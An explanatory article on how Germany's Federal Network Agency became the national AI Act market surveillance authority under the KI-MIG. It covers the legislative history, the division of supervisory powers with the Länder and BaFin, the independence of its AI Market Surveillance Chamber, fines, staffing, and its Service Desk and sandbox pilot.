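# The Bundesnetzagentur as Germany's AI Act authority under Klaus Müller

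## How did a network regulator become Germany's AI Act authority?

The Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency) is the federal authority that regulates Germany's energy, telecommunications, postal and rail networks. It is based in Bonn and began as the regulator for post and telecoms. Since 29 July 2026 it has also been Germany's main market surveillance authority for the AI Act, the EU law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. In this role it checks whether AI systems follow the law, and can order corrections or take systems off the market. It does so under a national law, the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act (KI-MIG), which took two governments and almost two years to produce.

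The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices outright. Examples in *AI Act*, a report on the bill by the German technology news site heise online, include emotion recognition in workplaces or schools and systems that rate people on their social behaviour. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems only under strict duties. A system can be high-risk under either Annex I or Annex III. Annex I lists EU product laws, for instance on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity check. Annex III lists sensitive uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, hiring, education, access to basic services, policing, migration and justice. The Act also sets transparency rules, so that people know when they are talking to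 a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.

Under Article 70 of the AI Act, each member state had until 2 August 2025 to choose the authorities that would enforce the Act. Each had to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which authorises the private testing organisations that certify products. One of the market surveillance authorities also serves as the single contact point. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, the large models on which others build their products. It therefore supervises the model behind ChatGPT, while a German authority would normally supervise a recruitment tool that a German firm builds on that model.

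### Why not a new authority?

The "traffic light" coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP chose the Bundesnetzagentur in September 2024. The economics ministry announced the choice over a weekend, in a LinkedIn post that left out what the government had agreed. heise online's *AI regulation* gives the details, which the ministry supplied on request. Authorities that already supervised a kind of product would continue to do so, including any AI in it: the Federal Motor Transport Authority for cars, the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices for medical devices, and the financial supervisor BaFin for finance. But the AI Act also extends market surveillance to fields that had never had any, such as AI in the workplace or in border control, and the government gave those to the Bundesnetzagentur.

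The government chose the Bundesnetzagentur mainly because of its other digital work. The agency already coordinated German enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and had or would soon have a central role under two EU data laws. The government hoped to avoid duplicate structures and make the laws fit together.

The federal and state data protection authorities, supported by their European colleagues, claimed sole responsibility for AI supervision, while some people wanted a completely new body. Karsten Wildberger, who took over the project as digital minister after the change of government, answered the second group when the cabinet passed the bill in February 2026. "We are not building an additional bloated authority," heise online quotes him as saying, and he pointed to existing structures and proven contacts. This is a reasonable argument against a new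 body but a weak one against the data protection authorities, which also already exist. The overlap with the platform and data laws is a better argument against their claim, but it didn't end the dispute, which moved on to the supervision of AI in policing, migration and justice.

Industry associations mostly welcomed the choice. The KI Bundesverband's *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a position paper from the association of German AI companies, welcomed a clear point of contact, especially for start-ups and smaller firms, but asked for changes to limit bureaucracy. *KI-MIG*, from the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, praised the decision to bundle market surveillance at the agency and asked that capable authorities be built up quickly. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Susanne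 Dehmel of the digital industry association Bitkom spoke of good news for every company that develops or uses AI, since firms would now know who is responsible for what. Sarah Bäumchen, managing director of the electrical industry association ZVEI, was less enthusiastic, complaining that the German law could not fix the design of the AI Act itself, which in her view regulates industrial products twice.

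### A late bill

A first ministry draft, known as KIMÜG, circulated around the turn of 2024–25, after the coalition had collapsed. Following new elections, a coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD set up the Digital Ministry under Wildberger. In August 2025, Germany still had no law naming its AI Act authorities.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), the new ministry's draft, is dated 11 September 2025 and still has a placeholder for the costs to the administration. The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reached the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 9 March. The change of government is a fair excuse for the missed deadline, but a weaker one for the five months between the ministry's draft and the cabinet decision.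 The Greens, now in opposition, said in committee that they had already called in October 2025 for the government to act.

### The Länder ask for less power

Germany's 16 federal states, the Länder, normally enforce EU law themselves and tend to guard that right, but they wanted to hand over much of the enforcement of the AI Act. Baden-Württemberg began the effort in September 2025 with a motion in the Bundesrat, the chamber where the state governments vote. *Antrag des Landes Baden-Württemberg* (2025) called for the Act to be enforced at EU or federal level as a matter of principle, and the Bundesrat passed a resolution to that effect on 17 October. In December the chancellor and the heads of the state governments agreed on a modernisation agenda under which the federation and the Länder would pool complex enforcement tasks, and it named the AI Act as a suitable case.

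The government took until 23 March 2026 to respond to the resolution, which it rejected. The Bundesregierung (2026) defended what it called a "hybrid" approach, in which existing authorities keep their sectors and the agency takes whatever has no supervisor yet. Four days later, the Bundesrat raised 18 points on the bill itself. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) contains these points and the government's replies.

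The Bundesrat's first and most important point concerned AI in the products covered by Annex I, Section A. For these, the bill named the authorities that already check the products, many of which belong to the Länder. The Bundesrat wanted to strike the paragraph assigning them this role and give the whole field to the Bundesnetzagentur. EU law allows this, since Article 74(3) makes the existing product authority the default but lets a member state depart from it. The Bundesrat argued that the federation and the Länder would otherwise both build up the same expertise, that specialists are scarce, and that different offices would interpret the same rules differently.

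The government replied that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system apart from the product that contains it, so an authority has to assess the machine or toy as a whole. It also wanted companies to keep the office they already know as a "one-stop shop", which it said the affected industries had widely requested. State offices that lack AI expertise can turn to the agency's new Coordination and Competence Centre, which advises other authorities and promotes uniform interpretation of the AI Act.

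The government and the Bundesrat each accused the other's model of creating double structures, and each had a point. Under the government's model, a toy maker deals with one authority, but up to 16 Länder have to learn how to examine AI. The Bundesrat's model would have put the expertise in one place but left the toy maker with two supervisors. Which is worse depends on how hard it is to hire people who can examine AI systems, and both sides more or less agreed that it is hard. That somewhat favours the Bundesrat's model, unless the new centre turns out to be very good at lending out its staff.

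The government's objection was constitutional when it came to AI that the Länder and municipalities use themselves, including in their police forces. It had serious doubts that a federal authority could legally supervise state bodies at all. It refused even a twelve-month transition period, because the agency would have supervised them in the meantime. For the same reason, the centre can only advise state authorities, not decide for them, because the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, forbids mixed administration. The government did promise to examine whether a Land could transfer its supervision to the agency by treaty.

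The Bundesrat gave tax software as one example of the Länder's concerns. Their tax offices share software through a joint programme called KONSENS, in which one Land develops a tool and all of them use it. Under the bill, up to 16 authorities could each assess the same tool and reach different results. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority responsible for the developing tax office should decide for all the Länder. The government said it would look into this too.

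The Bundesrat also wanted BaFin to supervise all AI in the firms it oversees, so that a bank would not face two AI authorities. The government declined. BaFin supervises a bank's credit-scoring system, while the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the tool that sorts the bank's job applications. The government expected borderline cases to be rare and quickly settled.

The Bundesrat also disputed the government's cost estimate for the Länder and their municipalities, which was about €33.1 million a year plus a one-off €28,000. It said that the one-off figure did not reflect reality and that the deadlines of the cost survey had been too short for valid estimates. The government stood by its numbers because it had extrapolated them from Länder that account for 76.5% of all state market surveillance work. Still, €28,000 comes to €1,750 per Land, which is hard to believe for setting up new supervisory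 structures unless nearly all of the effort counts as running costs. The government refused to share the costs in any case, because under the Basic Law whoever has the task also pays for it.

### Committee, vote and publication

The Bundestag's digital committee heard ten experts on 23 March, among them the agency's president, Klaus Müller. It finished its work on 10 June. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the committee left the division between the agency and the Länder essentially as it was and tried to make the parts work together better. Its main changes were these:

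- A joint federal and state committee on AI, in which the market surveillance authorities coordinate their work.
- A more active role for the Coordination and Competence Centre, which can now offer training and non-binding recommendations for checks on its own initiative.
- A first evaluation of the whole structure after 18 months at the latest, before the one after three years that the government had already planned.
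- A non-public register at the agency for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure.
- Responsibility for insurance brokers and some other financial intermediaries, which the committee assigned expressly to the agency.

The amendments include neither the treaty option nor the rule for shared tax software. An accompanying resolution calls for the agency to develop indicators of how well its advice to companies works.

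In committee, the CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the amended bill, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. The AfD called the structure a bureaucratic monster, with 43 new posts at the agency and €49 million in extra costs a year. That figure is correct if it includes the Länder's costs as well as the federal share of €15.9 million. The Greens objected to too few resources, unclear responsibilities and a lack of truly independent oversight. The Left welcomed the supervisory structures as overdue but also doubted their independence.

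The Bundestag passed the law the next evening, 11 June, shortly before ten. heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law* reports that the coalition voted in favour and the AfD, the Greens and the Left voted against, so the Left seems to have hardened its position overnight. The official Bundestag minutes (2026) give only the result, without votes by party. Bitkom, which welcomed the legal certainty, also warned at the time that the Länder might judge identical AI systems differently, the same objection the Bundesrat had raised.

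The Bundesrat had one more chance to stop or delay the law. Its digital committee recommended calling the mediation committee, in which both chambers negotiate over a disputed bill, to have the law fundamentally revised. The reasons in the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) repeat the points from March and add a legal route through Article 87(3) of the Basic Law, which lets the federation create its own administrative powers by statute. The full chamber decided not to call for mediation in a single-sentence decision dated 10 July, the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The Länder thus let the law pass without formally consenting to it. Hamburg, for example, abstained on the question of mediation, as the Hamburger Senat (2026) recorded. In the Bundesrat, an abstention has the effect of a no vote because every decision needs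 a majority of all votes.

The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) is dated 22 July and appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July. The agency took up its new role the next day, four days short of a year after the EU's deadline.

### Which duties apply, and from when

The AI Act takes effect in stages. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under the original timetable, the transparency duties and the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the duties for AI in Annex I products were due a year later.

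While the KI-MIG was still in parliament, the EU began to rewrite that timetable. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" on AI (Europäische Kommission, *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI*, 2025), a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. The proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards, with a latest start date of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It left the bans in force and kept the August 2026 date for most of the transparency duties. By June 2026 the Council of member state governments had approved the changes in principle, and the Bundestag committee expected the EU to finish before 2 August, when the Annex III duties would otherwise have begun.

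The omnibus also changed who supervises what. It moves machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where product law sets most of the AI requirements. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write these requirements for machines. The committee adjusted the KI-MIG in advance so that the machinery authorities can still get help from the agency's centre. Another part of the Commission's proposal would make the AI Office responsible for supervising certain systems built on general-purpose models, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. This would take some cases away from the national authorities, and the Bundesregierung was still examining the proposal in March 2026.

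## Which AI systems does it supervise, and what can it do about them?

Under section 2 of the KI-MIG, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises compliance with the AI Act unless the law names another authority. The law names quite a few:

- The existing product authorities supervise AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices.
- BaFin supervises AI that banks, insurers and other firms under its oversight use in direct connection with a regulated financial activity.
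- Each Land decides who supervises the AI that its own public bodies and municipalities use.
- The Länder also decide who supervises AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising. The government expected this to be the state media authorities, which are independent of government. The broadcaster Deutsche Welle has supervisory rules of its own.

The agency supervises most of the AI uses listed in Annex III, including those in the workplace, education and critical infrastructure. It also supervises AI in one group of Annex I products, wireless devices, because it was already the market surveillance authority for radio equipment (Bundesnetzagentur, *Market surveillance*). In all these fields, it enforces the bans, the transparency duties and the high-risk rules (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

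Federal tax and customs authorities are a special case. The agency may investigate the AI they use to administer taxes, but it needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before it enforces anything. If the two have not agreed by a deadline the agency can set, the case passes to the ministry, which oversees the authority under investigation. The federal government justified this by the special position of the federal tax administration in the Basic Law, and noted that the ministry would have to act independently and impartially. But the ministry can take over any such case by withholding its agreement, which makes this the weakest supervision in the law. The Bundestag extended the rule to the VBL, the pension institution for public employees.

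### Four cases

Suppose a company in Munich uses software to rank job applicants. Annex III covers hiring, so the software is normally high-risk. The agency is responsible because no exception applies. The company is not a public body, the software is not part of an Annex I product, and ranking applicants is not a regulated financial activity. If the city of Munich uses the same software in its personnel office, an authority chosen by Bavaria supervises that use. If a federal ministry uses it, the agency is responsible.

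A bank's credit scoring also falls under Annex III. BaFin supervises it because BaFin oversees the bank and the scoring is directly connected to a regulated financial activity, a connection for which the Bundesregierung gives credit scoring as an example. This includes credit scoring by large banks that the European Central Bank oversees directly, because the AI Act gives the central bank no market surveillance role.

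When a state police force uses face recognition, an authority named by the Land supervises the system. That authority must meet the AI Act's special independence requirements for biometrics in law enforcement. Annex III covers biometrics, and the KI-MIG assigns biometric systems used in law enforcement to the AI Market Surveillance Chamber, a panel of three at the agency, but the rule on public bodies of the Länder takes precedence. The agency can only forward complaints to the Land's authority and advise it.

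If the Federal Police use AI at an airport to assess whether travellers pose a security risk, Annex III covers this under border control. The Federal Police are a federal body, so the exception for the Länder does not apply and the Chamber is responsible. If the Federal Police and a state police force bought the same face-recognition software, the Chamber would supervise how the Federal Police use it and a Land authority would supervise how the state force uses it. The two supervisors could reach different conclusions.

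The DIHK (2026), the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, called the supervisory structure partly opaque and hard to follow. It wanted companies to be able to see quickly which authority is responsible for them. An ordinary private company outside finance and media can usually find this out easily. It is harder for a supplier with customers in several of these groups, because its product may have a different supervisor at each customer. The agency must publish the tasks and contact details of all the authorities on its website, which should help.

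Authorities can also disagree about the law itself. The Coordination and Competence Centre is meant to prevent this, although it can only advise them. It can bring in outside experts for complex decisions.

### The AI Market Surveillance Chamber

The Chamber supervises high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration, asylum, border control, justice and democratic processes, except where public bodies of the Länder use it. The agency's president chairs the Chamber, the vice-presidents are its other members, and it decides by simple majority. Under section 4 of the KI-MIG, it is completely independent and neither seeks nor takes instructions. It uses the agency's staff, who answer only to the Chamber's members while they work for it. It can open cases on its own initiative.

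The Chamber does not review individual deployment orders. When police want to use remote biometric identification to find a suspect, for example, the AI Act requires a judge or another authority to approve it. The Chamber checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements and whether the police have documented its use, but not whether the operation was lawful. The courts can already review each operation, and the federal government wanted to avoid contradictory decisions by the Chamber and the courts. This division of labour makes sense, but someone who believes the police should never have scanned their face has to go to court.

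The data protection authorities have a much stronger claim to supervise AI in these fields than AI in general. Under Article 74(8) of the AI Act, member states can appoint either them or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence, which come from Articles 41 to 44 of the EU directive on data protection in policing. The Act names the data protection authorities first, and they already supervise how police forces handle personal data.

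The German government gave three reasons for choosing the agency instead. Splitting the work between authorities would make it unclear who is responsible. The data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation, so they might interpret the Act differently. And AI specialists are scarce, so two authorities would compete for them.

The arguments about unclear responsibility and scarce staff are less convincing because the same law divides AI supervision among BaFin, the product authorities, the media authorities and 16 Länder. A Land may even appoint its data protection authority to supervise its police. The argument about experience is stronger, because much of the work is checking technical documentation, accuracy and risk management, which is typical of product regulation. But a focus on fundamental rights is more of a qualification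 than a drawback for supervising AI in policing and migration.

The opposition parties mainly questioned the Chamber's independence. According to the Bundestag's committee report, the Left argued that the Chamber probably fails the AI Act's requirements because the same people run both it and the agency. The Greens wanted to place it in an independent office, modelled on the one that enforces the Digital Services Act, and to examine whether a single body independent of the state could supervise all the EU's digital laws. They also wanted the data protection authorities to write binding data protection guidelines for the market surveillance authorities. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted down the Greens' motion in committee.

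The government replied that an independent unit can be part of a larger authority as long as nobody can instruct or supervise it. The Federal President appoints the agency's president and vice-presidents, which satisfies the directive's rules on appointment, and a separate statute governs their terms of office and outside activities. The government modelled the Chamber on the agency's existing ruling chambers, which decide cases in its other fields. It had also considered making the whole agency independent or creating an independent department, but thought the Chamber was the best compromise between the legal requirements and practicality. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), an independent council that reviews the costs of federal bills, found that the ministry had examined alternatives and given understandable reasons for its choice. This finding does not address whether the Chamber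 complies with EU law.

The government has a good answer on appointments and instructions, but a weaker one on resources. Article 42 of the directive requires each supervisory authority to have its own staff and a separate public budget. The Chamber borrows its staff from the agency, and the KI-MIG gives it no budget of its own. Its members also have two roles. The president works under the Digital Ministry's supervision in other AI matters, but must act independently of it when a case concerns the Federal Police. This arrangement might work well in practice, but a court could find it insufficient.

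The agency has another double role when police, immigration or asylum authorities want to use a biometric system that needs an outside conformity check. The market surveillance authority carries out that check instead of a private testing body, so the agency may approve a system and later have to decide whether it was compliant.

### From a complaint to an order

Anyone who believes that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to the agency. If another authority is responsible, the agency forwards the complaint and tells the person where it went. If the responsible authority receives a complaint directly, it keeps the complaint and sends the agency a copy, so the agency should have a national overview of complaints. The law sets no deadline for dealing with them, and the Greens' proposal for binding deadlines failed in committee. Germany's whistleblower law now also protects employees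 who report breaches of the AI Act.

The agency's investigative powers come mainly from the EU's general Market Surveillance Regulation, to which the KI-MIG refers. The agency can demand documents and technical data, carry out unannounced inspections, enter business premises, and obtain samples under a false identity to take them apart. Section 11 of the KI-MIG limits entry to normal business hours, except to prevent urgent dangers to public safety. The agency can also inspect and test samples remotely, for instance through a programming interface, and can hire outside technicians to help. Remote access is probably the most useful of these powers, since many AI systems run on a server and visiting an office would reveal little about them.

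The AI Act also gives the agency access to the data a provider used to train and test a high-risk system. The agency can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess the system and has exhausted other ways of checking it. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, but the agency can review a judgement that a system is not.

If a system poses a risk and breaks the rules, the agency orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the agency can restrict or ban the system. It can also order measures against a system that follows the rules but is still dangerous. When a problem extends beyond Germany, the agency must inform the European Commission and the other member states through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which already passes on such warnings for many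 other products.

Companies can challenge orders from BaFin and the agency, but they have to follow BaFin's orders even while they appeal. The same applies to orders on AI in radio equipment and some medical devices. The KI-MIG has no such rule for the agency's other orders, so the maker of a recruitment tool can normally delay one by suing, unless the agency declares the order immediately enforceable and gives reasons.

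Before the agency acts against a public body, it must inform the authority that oversees that body, usually a ministry, and give it time to comment. It can skip this step in an emergency, unless the body is a law enforcement authority, so the Chamber always has to wait for a ministry's comments before it takes measures against the police. Rules protecting sources and classified information also limit what data the agency can collect, although the law allows exceptions where the agency needs the data for its work.

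The agency also keeps the non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy and water supply. Providers must register a system before they put it on the market, and federal bodies must register before they use one. Public bodies of the Länder are exempt from the provider's duty to register. Other market surveillance authorities can obtain the entries they need for their own cases.

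### Fines

Article 99 of the AI Act has three levels of fines, which depend on a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. For larger companies the higher of the two limits applies, and for small and medium-sized ones the lower. Section 15 of the KI-MIG adds a separate German fine for duties that Article 99 does not cover. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fines are:

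| Breach | Limit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €70 million |
| Main duties of providers and users, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | €30 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €10 million |
| Duties under section 15 of the KI-MIG | €50,000 | €50,000 |

The €50,000 limit covers companies that withhold documents from the authorities, fail to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, or refuse to explain an AI-assisted decision to the person it affects. This is very little for a large company. A bank with a turnover of €1 billion that skips the fundamental rights assessment for its credit scoring risks a fine of at most 0.005% of its turnover.

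The limit also creates an odd incentive, because a company that sends the agency misleading documents risks €10 million, while one that sends nothing seems to risk only €50,000. The gap is smaller for providers of high-risk systems, who have a separate duty to demonstrate compliance on request and risk up to 3% of turnover if they breach it. Section 15 also refers to the AI Act as it stood in June 2024, so Parliament may have to update the section when the EU changes the duties it lists.

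Most users in the Chamber's fields are public bodies, which no authority can fine, so the Chamber has to rely on orders against them. It can still fine the private companies that supply them. If a company contests a fine, the public prosecutor can drop the case only with the consent of the authority that imposed the fine.

### Staff, money and first results

The German government estimated that the new tasks would cost the agency €13.531 million a year from 2026 to 2028. This includes €3.678 million for staff, €1.137 million for materials and €1.416 million for overheads. Another €6.3 million a year is mainly for IT, the regulatory sandbox and a link to the EU's database of AI systems, and one-off costs add €1 million a year until 2028.

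The plan provides for 43 posts, of which 33.2 are for specialist work and 9.8 for support such as personnel and IT. The bill's estimates of the working time for each task also add up to almost exactly 43 posts, if one post is 1,600 hours a year. About 18 of them are for market surveillance, including the Chamber's work. Complaints and tests of high-risk systems under real conditions account for almost six each. The agency has to approve these tests in advance, but if it does not answer an application within 30 days, the test counts as approved.

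Only four posts are for the Coordination and Competence Centre, and fewer than two are for fines. Four people are not many to advise all the product authorities, BaFin and 16 Länder, even with outside experts, so the government's main answer to the Länder, that the Centre would make up for their lack of AI expertise, looks rather optimistic. BaFin's estimate for market surveillance is nearly 20 posts, slightly more than the agency's, although BaFin covers only one sector. The government admitted that its estimates were very uncertain and might need adjusting later.

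The KI-MIG does not require the agency to publish how many complaints it receives or investigations it opens. The Greens wanted the agency to analyse complaints and publish the results regularly, but this proposal failed with the rest of their motion. The Bundesnetzagentur's announcement of 29 July, its first day in the role, describes its new tasks and mentions no cases. Early cases will probably concern banned practices and transparency, because the digital omnibus was meant to postpone the high-risk duties.

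Only the Chamber has to report publicly on its work. Its first annual report, for 2026, is due in the Bundestag by 31 March 2027. The report may be short because it will cover just five months and the Chamber supervises only high-risk systems.

The government has to evaluate the whole supervisory structure by 29 January 2028, and again by 29 July 2029. Both times it must consult the agency and report to the Bundestag. If the high-risk duties for Annex III start on 2 December 2027, the latest date in the Commission's proposal, the first evaluation will cover less than two months of their operation. The government can examine whether the authorities work well together, but it will probably be too early to judge how well they supervise high-risk AI.

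## What help do the AI Service Desk and the regulatory sandbox give?

The agency began advising companies on the AI Act almost 13 months before it could enforce the law. Its AI Service Desk (KI-Service Desk) opened on 3 July 2025, when Wildberger presented it at an AI conference in Frankfurt. Some sources date the launch to 2024, perhaps confusing the desk with a similarly named service at Austria's regulator that has a legal basis from that year.

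The AI Service Desk is mainly a website. At launch, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025) described it as a service primarily for businesses, especially smaller companies and start-ups, but also for authorities and other organisations. The site explains the rules with examples, points to free staff training and hosts the AI Compliance Compass, an online questionnaire. The agency also publishes answers to common questions, information on technical standards and a podcast. Users can contact the agency's staff individually.

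However, a company can't get a ruling on its own system. On the desk's start page, the Bundesnetzagentur describes its information as non-binding guidance and notes that only the national courts and the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act bindingly. Under Section 12 of the KI-MIG, companies can get general information, but only public bodies can get individual advice. A public body can ask whether its software counts as an AI system, or as high-risk under Annex III, but the responsible federal or Land ministry must first sign an agreement to cover the costs and staff posts. The agency has to publish the main reasons for its advice, so companies with similar software can read them.

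This is a strange order of priority for a service aimed at businesses. The likely reason is that the agency has far too few people to assess every start-up individually.

### The Compliance Compass

Agency staff presented the Compass at an online meeting on 18 September 2025. According to the slides, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Die Risikoklassifizierung nach der KI-Verordnung* (2025), it takes less than 15 minutes. Each question comes with a short explanation and the relevant article of the Act. Users can run the whole check or only one of its four parts:

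1. Is it an AI system? The system must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A payroll program that only applies rules written by people would normally fall outside the Act. The questions also cover the Act's scope, which excludes private use, for example.
2. Is the practice prohibited? The slides list eight banned practices, including harmful manipulation, the untargeted collection of facial images and predicting crimes from personal profiles.
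3. Is it high-risk? For Annex III, working in a sensitive field isn't enough. The system must have one of the listed uses and pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
4. Do transparency duties apply? Article 50 covers systems that interact with people, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes.

One of the agency's examples in the presentation is Synthesia's video generator, which turns text into videos with artificial presenters. It is an AI system because it infers from the text what video to produce. Making an ordinary training video is not a banned practice. The generator is not high-risk either, because this use is not listed in Annex III and the generator is not part of a regulated product. On the fourth question, transparency, the agency puts the generator under Article 50(1), so Synthesia, as the provider, must make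 sure people know they are dealing with AI.

The agency's choice of paragraph is slightly odd. A video generator mostly produces synthetic content, which the provider has to mark as artificial under Article 50(2). Both paragraphs probably apply. The result also depends on the intended purpose, as the agency explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. If an employer used artificial presenters to interview and rate job applicants, the answer to the third question would be different.

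The Compass is most useful for the many systems that clearly fall outside the stricter rules. In borderline cases, the user still has to judge whether a risk is significant. If the user judges wrongly, the Compass gives a wrong result, and the company remains responsible for it.

### AI literacy and the network meetings

In June 2025, shortly before the desk opened, the agency published a paper on Article 4 of the AI Act, the duty that affected the most companies at the time. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and users of AI systems to make sure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Even a small firm that only used a chatbot had to comply. The agency did not yet have its new role, but an economics ministry decree of 4 April 2025 allowed it to prepare for the Act.

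The Bundesnetzagentur's *KI-Kompetenzen nach Artikel 4 KI-Verordnung* (2025) recommends that organisations first find out who uses which systems, for what purpose and at what risk, then choose suitable training, refresh it regularly and document it. One of its examples is the energy company EnBW, which offers basic courses for beginners, specialist training for data experts and separate support for managers. The paper is perhaps most useful on what Article 4 did not require: standardised courses, external certificates, an AI officer or advance checks by an authority. Knowing this could save a small firm quite a bit of money on certificates.

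The agency also runs network meetings, where companies can put questions to its staff. After the meeting on 24 June 2025, it published written answers in *Grundlagen der KI-Verordnung und Aufbau von KI-Kompetenz* (2025). One participant asked whether a short note was enough to prove AI literacy. The agency replied that there was in principle no duty to document training, but recommended recording the content, participants, length and date. It also warns in the literacy paper that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, so a cautious company will follow the recommendation as if it were binding.

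Other answers varied in usefulness. The agency answered a question about discrimination in training data by naming statistical methods, technical standards and further reading. Asked when AI in education is high-risk, it mostly referred to Annex III and noted that the Commission had not yet issued guidelines. The desk depends on the Commission for many of the answers companies want most.

At the same meeting, an agency official reported that four in ten companies using AI offered measures to build AI literacy, almost five months after the duty to do so began. Companies clearly needed information. It is hard to tell whether the desk has met that need, because the agency's announcements and presentations include no figures on visitors, enquiries or completed Compass checks.

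The digital omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and, according to the agency, changed the literacy requirements, so companies can no longer rely on the June 2025 paper alone. Some of the desk's English pages also need updating, which is a real weakness in a service whose main product is reliable information. In its FAQ, the agency reports that the omnibus extended the high-risk deadlines, but the same page still lists transitional dates from the original timetable. The start page still gives August 2027 as the start of full application, next to a link to the July 2026 announcement of the agency's new powers.

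Few outsiders have assessed the desk itself. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an article on a data protection consultancy's blog, argues that the data protection authorities usually matter more than the agency to companies using AI. The consultancy has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the claim is plausible for a firm that feeds customer data into a chatbot. The Compass covers only the AI Act, so a reassuring result does not mean the firm may use the data.

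### The regulatory sandbox

For difficult cases, the KI-MIG provides for an AI regulatory sandbox (KI-Reallabor). A developer and the authority agree on a plan with aims, a time limit and safeguards. The developer then builds, trains or tests the system under supervision before it goes on the market. The sandbox does not suspend the law, unlike the experimentation clauses in some German statutes. The German name can mislead because it is also used for projects with no regulatory role (ZEVEDI, 2026).

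Section 13 of the KI-MIG requires the agency to set up and run at least one sandbox, and other competent authorities may run their own. The agency must involve the responsible data protection authority, which assesses whether a developer may reuse personal data in the sandbox. The AI Act gives smaller companies and start-ups priority access, and the KI-MIG extends this to universities, their spin-offs and research institutions if they meet the selection criteria and access helps bring a system from applied research to market. All of them need a seat or branch in the EU.

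At the end, the participant receives an exit report on the work and its results and, on request, written proof of the activities. Neither document is a certificate, but market surveillance authorities and testing bodies should take both into account favourably, which may speed up the conformity assessment.

The agency tested the sandbox procedure from May to December 2025 with Hesse's digital ministry and the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection. ZEVEDI, a research network of Hessian universities, studied the project as it ran and wrote the final report, *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor“* (2026). Hesse's digital ministry funds ZEVEDI, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

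Two start-ups developing medical devices took part. The authorities drew up a schedule for each, worked through it over about five months and brought in outside specialists where needed. Both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data that it could safely use under the law, so there was no technical testing. The participants spent much of their time on how the AI Act fits together with medical device and data protection law.

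The companies received exit reports with recommendations, and the project produced a detailed roadmap for medical devices that contain high-risk AI. The Bundesnetzagentur's announcement of 17 March 2026, *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded*, presents the roadmap as one of the main results. According to ZEVEDI, the companies also benefited from access to experts and from learning which authorities were responsible for what, which suggests that the German system is complicated.

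The pilot showed that authorities can guide a company through overlapping laws, but it could not show whether they can supervise the testing of a working AI system, which is harder. Two cases from one industry are also a narrow basis for general conclusions. And since the agency does not supervise AI in medical devices, it would not normally carry out market surveillance of either product.

Companies tended to expect more advice than a sandbox can give, because the authorities point out legal requirements but do not act as the company's lawyers. ZEVEDI therefore recommends admitting only projects that raise a fundamental legal question that interests other companies and that an ordinary law firm could not easily settle. The project should have testable software but still be open to changes. The appliedAI Institute similarly wants priority for systems that are highly novel, legally uncertain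 and useful to society.

These criteria make sense if the aim is to learn from a few cases and publish the lessons. But a start-up with an ordinary question about its own product will often find the Service Desk too general and the sandbox too selective. It will probably have to pay a lawyer, although both services were meant to make that less necessary.

The permanent sandbox does not appear to be open yet. The AI Act originally required every member state to have one by 2 August 2026. On 29 July 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur still described setting it up as a future task, while the Service Desk was already running. The agency's FAQ in November explained how sandboxes work and reported on the pilot, but did not announce an opening. The omnibus brought what the agency calls "extensions for regulatory sandboxes", but the FAQ gives no new date.

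### Tests outside the sandbox

Developers can test a high-risk system on real people without waiting for the sandbox. Under section 14 of the KI-MIG, they submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority responsible for the system. The authority must approve the test if it meets the conditions in Article 60 of the AI Act, and the test counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days.

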